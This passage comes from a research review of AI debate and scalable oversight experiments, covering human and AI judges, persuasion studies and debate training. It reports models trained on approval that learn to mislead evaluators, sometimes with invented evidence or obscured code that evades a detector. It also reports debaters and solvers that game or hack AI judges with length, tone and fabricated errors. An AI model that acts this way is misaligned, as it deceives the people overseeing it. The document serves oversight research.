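The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that judges would get by guessing. If 92 people guessed at random, they would do at least that well about 9% of the time. On the measure used for earlier debates, these judges accepted 57.6% of correct claims and 42.4% of incorrect ones, a discrimination of about 15 points, compared with 76 points for Khan and colleagues' judges.

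Two more groups make it less likely that the result was luck. They read debates and answered again before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, it rose from 48% to 59%. A group that large would very rarely score that high by guessing. Debate therefore seems to have helped by about ten points, though judges were still wrong about two times in five.

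The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. Of the 23 people who changed their answer after a debate, 19 changed it to the right one. If people had switched at random, we would expect 13 or 14 to do so, because more of them started out wrong. The low start explains part of the 16-point gain, but probably not all of it.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, because the before-and-after change was significant for debate but not for consultancy. That is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. By a simple test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 25% of the time. Comparing how much each group changed is more favourable to debate, since that gap would arise by chance about 3% of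 the time, but this figure doesn't adjust for the groups' different starting points or for the number of comparisons in the study.

Judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they believed beforehand. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among judges who had chosen the false broad statement, and from 62% to 70% among those who had chosen the true one. The first group improved more but was still wrong more often than right.

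Another group of judges read a debate on one narrow question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, almost the same as judges who answered the question they had read about. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, which is possible, but this group's accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

Another problem is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the relevant fields checked them. The "false" statement about the 1970s, for example, is closer to the truth than intended, because the United States funded the development of a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress ended the funding in 1971. On questions like this, a judge could be marked wrong because they know the subject well.

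The rules may also have made some lies easier to catch. Each debater had to argue in line with one of the broad statements, because models trained to be truthful tend to drift towards agreeing with each other. The dishonest debater therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed at all. A more skilful liar would have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the policy.

### Claims people already have views on

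*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One concerned whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

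GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges could question it over three rounds, and it cited reference sources that the researchers had supplied. So the judges got some evidence as well as argument, though they had no tool to verify it. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
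| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its ten-point lead over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream judges, who got worse when they talked to a single consultant. Among sceptics the lead was under five points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

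The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably smaller.

Overall, the judges accepted about 84% of the consultant's correct claims and 63% of its incorrect ones, a difference of 21 points. Debate raised that difference to 40 points. But in half the cases behind these figures, the consultant was arguing for what the judge already believed, whereas in flagging, the model always argues against the judge's answer.

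### When the model disputes the judge's own answer

Both studies recorded an answer before the judge heard any argument, so we can see how often judges abandoned wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones. The percentages below follow from the published counts and rates:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known science, debate | 35% | 11% |
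| Little-known science, consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19, only consultants who disputed the judge's answer | 75% | 51% |

In both studies, judges who started with the right answer were much less likely to be talked out of it in a debate than in a consultancy. Debate didn't correct more mistakes than consultancy did. This may be because a judge who hears a persuasive case against the right answer needs somebody to defend it, and in a consultancy nobody does.

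The experiment in the last row is the closest of these to flagging. A single model disputed an answer that a human judge had already given, and the judge decided whether to switch. Here *h* is 75% and *f* is 51%. The judges gave up their own answer in about 60% of these disputes, often when they shouldn't have.

With those numbers, consulting the judge is worthwhile only if the model is right in about 40% to 66% of disputes. Above that range, the overseer would do better to accept every flag, and below it, to ignore them all. In the experiment, the consultant was right in 37% of the disputes, which is below the range. The judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 59%, so they would have done better to ignore the consultant.

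If a second model defends the judge's answer, as in a debate, *h* is 45% and *f* is 15%. Discrimination rises only from 24 points to 30, and the judge becomes much more conservative, keeping more right answers and more wrong ones. If the challenger is right in half of disputes, judges would be right about 65% of the time with a debate and 62% with a single challenger. If the challenger is right in 61% of disputes, as in the earlier example of a model with 90% accuracy overall, judges would be right more often with a single challenger (65%) than with a debate (60%).

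Neither study was designed for this comparison, and the consultant argued for an assigned answer rather than making honest mistakes. Still, debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is probably larger than the gain an overseer would get from adding a defender to every flag. That gain would depend on whether the overseer is more worried about losing good labels or keeping bad ones.

Strong initial confidence made mistakes harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer changed it after a third of debates, compared with 62% for those who began at most 40% sure. Professional labellers defending their own work might well behave like the more confident judges.

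### Filtering by confidence, voting and discussion

An overseer can choose to act only on confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from their debate and deliberation groups and checked whether more confident verdicts were more accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts, 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the higher cutoff, and these figures imply that the rest were about 56% accurate.

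Filtering by confidence therefore helped, but a quarter of the verdicts that passed the highest cutoff were still wrong. By contrast, when Khan and colleagues' judges ruled on a story hidden from them, the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and made up nearly two thirds of the total.

Confidence after a consultancy is a worse guide. In the science experiment, people's confidence rose by 16 points after they talked to a consultant, while their accuracy fell slightly. The COVID-19 study measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better:

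Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not, so lower is better. Someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, so their stated confidence was slightly more informative than always saying 50%. They scored 0.335 after consultancies, so there it was less informative. Even after debates, judges who said they were more than 80% sure were overconfident.

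Combining judges' answers helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate without talking to each other. The majority answer in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after, the highest of any method they tried with people. After the debate, weighting got only two more groups right than the majority vote did, 47 instead of 45.

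Voting helped about as much as it would if people's errors were independent. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. Voting didn't remove mistakes that people shared, and an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether most of a group shares one. Where most of a group had started with the false broad belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time after the debate, compared with 86% where most had started with the true one.

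The researchers also assembled these groups from people who had already taken part. A new experiment that fixed the voting method in advance would be better evidence.

Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy, but their confidence rose. In one condition, two to four people who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. They were 63% accurate before the discussion and 62% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a change well within chance, and confidence rose again. Discussion might help more if people had useful knowledge to share, but here everyone had read the same debate and nobody was an expert.

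### Non-programmers judging code

The science and COVID-19 questions test knowledge but require only simple reasoning. For a harder test, researchers at New York University asked people who couldn't program to decide what a computer program would do.

Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, one of which was wrong. The judge had to pick the correct output using a search engine and help from either two debaters or one consultant. If people who knew nothing about code could do this reliably, it would suggest that human experts might one day supervise systems that understand things no human does.

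The team ran two pilots with five judges, who had all worked on Khan and colleagues' debates. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions. The first pilot used fairly easy questions with GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't argue competently for the wrong answers. The second used harder questions with Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions contained any hint of misleading someone, so the researchers removed those hints. They also gave the models a step-by-step record of what the program computed. The dishonest side got a version that another copy of the model had altered to fit the wrong answer.

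The models still made obvious mistakes, now on both sides. The researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because they couldn't get a model to lie convincingly. They didn't count this as a failure of debate, because judges did so well with a single consultant that the experiment never created the danger debate is supposed to protect against.

With ten debates and ten consultancies, each pilot was too small to settle much anyway. If judges had been right in eight of ten debates, their true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 97%. Detecting a gap as large as the one Khan and colleagues found (88% against 78%) would take more than 200 debates and 200 consultancies. Having five people answer the same four questions also provides less information than 20 separate questions would, because one unusually easy question raises everyone's score.

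These small pilots showed that the experiment didn't work yet. Oddly, the judges hardly used the search engine and visited fewer than one website per session on average. A sensible judge would arguably ask both debaters what to search for. If judges need encouragement to check claims, an experiment that merely allows checking will underestimate what they could do.

Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, which removes one of the two obstacles, but they may be no more willing to lie.

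### AI models as stand-ins for people

Most experiments without a hidden text use weaker AI models as judges because human judges are expensive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* was an influential early example, although its models are now long out of date. In its experiments, judges who saw a debate weren't consistently more accurate than judges who answered the question alone when the debaters had no private information. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

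*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* investigated when debate helps. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem but lacked skill. For instance, one judge could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its debater solved 62.5%.

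The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended an answer it had chosen and no critic replied. This makes the comparison closer to flagging than most comparisons are.

Adding a critic raised the judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. In the three pairs that improved, the judges' acceptance of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while their acceptance of right ones barely changed. This is a better tradeoff between rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones than human judges achieved in the COVID-19 debates.

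Two things distinguished the successful pairs:

- *The critic knew better than the judge.* It was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, which was true in all five pairs.
- *The judge checked what the critic said.* In the successful pairs, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pair, this fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one, as the judge began summarising the two sides instead of checking them.

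With only five pairs, this is a plausible hypothesis more than an established rule. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether one alone would have been enough. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. For one pair, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14 points to 7.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The judges' scores were also within 3 points of the critic's, so the judges seem to have gained the critic's ability without adding to it. This raises the question of whether a human overseer should read the debate or just adopt the critic's verdict.

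Carro and colleagues gave their science debates to AI judges as well. These are the results for judges that answered from their own knowledge:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

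Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Gemma started far ahead of the human judges and finished below chance.

Panels of AI judges also behaved differently from human groups. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven with mixed models and personas improved from 58% to 64%. In panels of identical judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones, while the opposite happened in mixed panels. The mixed panels varied both model and persona, so we don't know which helped.

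Debate helped people more consistently than it helped these models. There are several possible reasons, the simplest being that the models already knew most of the answers. A judge that starts at 85% accuracy has little to gain from a debate and a lot to lose if a debater lies convincingly, whereas people started near 50%.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing some AI judges to hold a false broad belief. But a model told to play a sceptic isn't actually a sceptic. They also told the judges to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, and a model may have trouble following both instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4, judges given a false belief were right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, whereas people with false beliefs became more accurate.

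The size of the gap between judge and debater may also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater and Gemma too far below it. People are hard to place on that scale because they know less than any of these models about most subjects but may be better at noticing when someone is dodging a question. Models have also had a lot of training in answering questions but perhaps very little in judging arguments.

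In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when it imitated the views and backgrounds of the human judges and the debaters knew whom it was imitating, compared with 70.1% for the human judges themselves. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, but it agreed with individual human verdicts in only 68% of debates. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree in 58%. So even when an AI judge matches people's average accuracy, it often makes mistakes on different claims.

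## What happens when models become more persuasive or are trained to win approval

Nearly all the experiments tested judges against models that had not been trained to persuade them. Khan and colleagues came closest to testing judges against models that had, and found that more persuasive models made an AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. If a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the model adapts to that judge, so a judge who did well before training may do badly afterward.

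If a developer rewards a model whenever the judge accepts one of its claims, the model's average reward is the share of claims accepted, *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. Here *p* is the share of claims that are correct, and *h* and *f* are the shares of correct and incorrect claims that the judge accepts. Training reinforces anything that raises the average reward. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones. If the model learns to be right about 10 more claims in every 100, its reward rises by 5 percentage points. If it learns a style that makes the judge accept 10 more claims in every 100, right or wrong, its reward rises by 10 points. Unless the judge is perfect, a gain in persuasiveness raises the reward more than an equal gain in accuracy, and the difference is largest for the weakest judges. Accuracy may still be easier to improve, especially early in training,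 so we can't use the formula to predict how soon a model will start to rely on persuasion.

The overseer may also mistake a more persuasive model for a more accurate one. Suppose the model is right in half of disputes both before and after training, and the judge always accepts 80% of its correct claims (*h*). After training, the share of its incorrect claims that the judge accepts (*f*) rises from 30% to 50%, so the judge accepts 65% of all its claims instead of 55%. An overseer who uses that 65% and the old values of *h* and *f* to estimate how often the model is right (*p*) gets (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 70%. The model seems to have improved by 20 points, although it is right no more often than before.

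### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this happening with human evaluators. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, one that answered questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. The rewards were automatic imitations of human approval. For the stories, they tried one reward based on people's judgements of QuALITY arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

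The evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had the text and three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests.

| What the model learned from | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) |
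|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: judgements of QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories: general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost exactly the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The figures for *f* cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to the model failing on different questions.

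The evaluators were just as careful with the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Most of them still got worse individually, including 90% of those who judged programs. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

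After training on approval, the story model supported wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and contradicted itself less. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Nobody had told either model to deceive. An automatic detector that was nearly perfect at spotting programs from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on programs from the model trained on approval. Methods that catch deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that training has made hard to see.

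The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time and no opponent to point out errors. The programming reward also closely copied people's checking habits, agreeing with individual evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other. But a developer who wanted to imitate human feedback would aim for roughly that.

### Persuasive advisers

People who have only an adviser's words to go on are easier to mislead than the program evaluators, who could run the code, as an experiment with quiz questions shows. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 708 people each answer ten questions while chatting with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and for a wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers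 earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

| Persuader | Accepted when right (*h*) | Accepted when wrong (*f*) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | about 43 points |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | about 50 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, by 3.5 points when it was right and by 10.3 points when it was wrong. A developer who compared the two by how often people agreed with them would choose Claude, even though people were worse at judging its claims than the human persuaders' claims.

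Another 180 people took the quiz alone and got 70.2% right. People paired with Claude were 82.4% accurate when it argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. That averages about 69%, so on an even mix of good and bad advice they would have done just as well without it. (These accuracy figures don't quite match the acceptance rates, perhaps because some of the questions were forecasts.)

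More encouragingly, people learned to resist Claude's wrong answers. Their acceptance of these fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while their acceptance of its right answers showed no clear decline. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers also trusted it less afterwards. But Claude was wrong half the time, which gave them plenty of chances to catch it. A judge would have few such chances with a model that was wrong in one dispute out of twenty.

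A second model, DeepSeek v3, also beat the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers. Its lead when arguing for right answers was small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody had trained Claude or DeepSeek specifically to win these quizzes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested models optimised for persuasion, in experiments with 76,977 people on British political issues. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With two open models from Meta, this method moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

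The researchers and their automatic fact-checker also assessed more than 466,000 claims from the conversations. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Accuracy did not affect the reward model's scores, so the chat model was not penalized for inaccurate claims that persuaded people. Because political opinions have no agreed correct answers, the experiment could not measure how often people would have reached a wrong verdict.

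### Persuasion by volume

Persuasive models may have an advantage simply because they can say more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human experts, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. People rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an ordinary chat about another topic did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

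The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since practised against it. This restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

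The listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). If a judge can't distinguish good claims from bad ones, adding more of both is an easy way to make a case look stronger. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion doesn't prove that making more claims caused the persuasion. The restricted AI also had to write more slowly and use fewer words, and either change may have affected how persuasive it was.

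The effect extended to behaviour in another experiment, where an AI model raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In a later survey, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters less for disputes over labels, because a judge usually gives a verdict straight after reading the argument.

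The model had no opponent in these conversations, and the subject was usually what people thought of a policy. The conversations don't provide values of *h* and *f*, but they suggest that an overseer should be careful about letting a model write as much as it likes. Most of the debate experiments limited the length of each turn for both sides, which may be one reason their human judges did as well as they did, although nobody designed the limits to test this.

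### Style in a two-sided debate

A debater can rebut an opponent's false claim but may not be able to counter an authoritative tone or a long speech. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent any. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the stories.

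The researchers left some debates unchanged. In the others, they had one side's later speeches rewritten in one of four styles: building the argument around facts from the opening speeches, using logical fallacies, adding technical jargon, or adding length. They applied each style to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others.

The styles shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Training an AI debater on these verdicts would therefore reward it for using the styles, whichever suspect it was accusing.

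This average is half of a 17-point gap. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when the first speaker used one of the styles, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. But in the plain debates, they chose the first speaker 71% of the time. Compared with those debates, the styles helped the second speaker by 21 points and didn't help the first speaker. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this imbalance could be chance, but the styles may matter much more in some speaking positions than in others.

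None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, with about 75 judges per style. These results don't establish which style works best or whether all four work.

The researchers also screened the debates in advance, keeping a rewritten debate only if the new style had won over at least one of six AI judges and hadn't turned any of them the other way. So 8.6 points is an estimate for rhetoric that had already swayed an AI judge, and unscreened rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training on an AI judge's verdicts would screen rhetoric in a similar way, on a far larger scale. The experiment suggests that what wins over an AI judge can also win over people, but it doesn't show that models would discover these styles in training, since the researchers told them to use them.

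The judges did no better than guessing, even without the styles. By the published counts, they identified the culprit in about 51% of plain debates and 52% of all debates. Human judges had done far better in the QuALITY debates, where they could rely on verified quotations and had much more practice. Here the judges had to trust the debaters' accounts of the story.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. The researchers attribute this to speaking order, but they never swapped the speakers within a story. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. Showing every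 debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did with their AI judges, would separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

Judges whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect which stories the judges had, because almost all those who cited physical evidence had one of the two easiest. In one of these, about a stolen necklace, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. In the other story, those judges did slightly worse than the rest. Physical evidence presumably helps when a story contains a physical clue that settles the matter, which fits Fok and Weld's view that people judge well when they can check something. Relying on it didn't protect judges from the styles, though, since they still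 sided with the debater using one 69% of the time.

Recognising the rhetoric did not make judges better at finding the culprit. The 88 judges who correctly named the side with the altered style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But that side was telling the truth about half the time, and distrusting a style lowers *h* as well as *f*. Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

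### Training against an opponent

In those debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the added length or jargon. Supporters of debate would expect an opponent trained alongside the model to learn to expose the model's tricks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind test of this idea that used an AI judge instead of a human one.

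The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and it worked on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct without seeing the correct answer. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The larger model initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge. Because the judge stayed the same throughout training, any weakness it had remained exploitable.

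In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also wrote a critique arguing that the solution was wrong, and the judge read both. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers also trained the model on the true answers to set an upper limit.

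| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small, but the difference after the peak matters more. In the baseline, the judge's verdicts gradually lost their connection to the right answers, and the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

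The baseline model had learned to write for the judge, adopting an authoritative tone, skipping steps, and adding text meant to influence the verdict directly. The judge's checking became more superficial, and its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Most of this didn't appear with debate, although the solver still took shortcuts.

One version of the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but conceding lowered its reward, and by the end it rarely did. When a critic objects to nearly everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to work out whether the objection is right.

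Before the researchers limited the critic's length, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this. Similarly, in the experiments with human persuaders, the AI lost its advantage once it had to be brief. The researchers warn that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some such way. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

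The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge easier to exploit, and the critic began inventing errors that the judge believed. Letting the solver reply to the critique offset much of the damage, although the extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge.

Another test is less encouraging for the idea that truth has a natural advantage. It suggests that an opponent who knows the truth may still struggle to get a weak judge to accept it. The researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned only slowly, even though a separate test showed that it could learn to tell good solutions from bad ones.

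The results also depend on the setup. The DeepMind team contrasts its findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. In that study, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

An AI judged all the debates in the DeepMind experiment, and people may have different weaknesses. Mathematics problems with a single right answer are also easier to judge than most things people argue about. To train on human verdicts at this scale, developers would probably need an automated system that imitates human judgement, as in Wen and colleagues' study. The model being trained could then exploit that system's mistakes as well as those of the people it imitates.

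### How much the judge's ability matters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* states that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. This could be because the judge is simply poor at judging or because the model is more capable than the judge. The distinction matters to an overseer because models will eventually surpass a judge of fixed ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two very small models on school arithmetic problems with eight different AI judges. There was no debate, so each judge saw only the problem and the solution.

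Here is what happened to the smaller model with three of the judges, on problems it hadn't trained on:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end. The gap between judge and model was a weaker predictor, but 12 pairings were too few to rule it out. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a judge would handle a far more capable model.

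The smaller model didn't clearly improve even when Wang trained it on the true answers, so the judge can't be the only reason its accuracy stayed flat. The larger model improved by about five points when trained on the true answers, but not when trained on the judges' verdicts.

Even the best judge got much worse during training, accepting about a fifth of wrong answers at the start and about half by the end. One solution it accepted was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A person could have caught the error in seconds by redoing the sum, but someone reading only the judge's verdicts would not have known to check. To notice such a decline, an overseer would have to keep testing the judge on claims with known answers throughout training, and the model would have to be unable to tell those claims from the rest.
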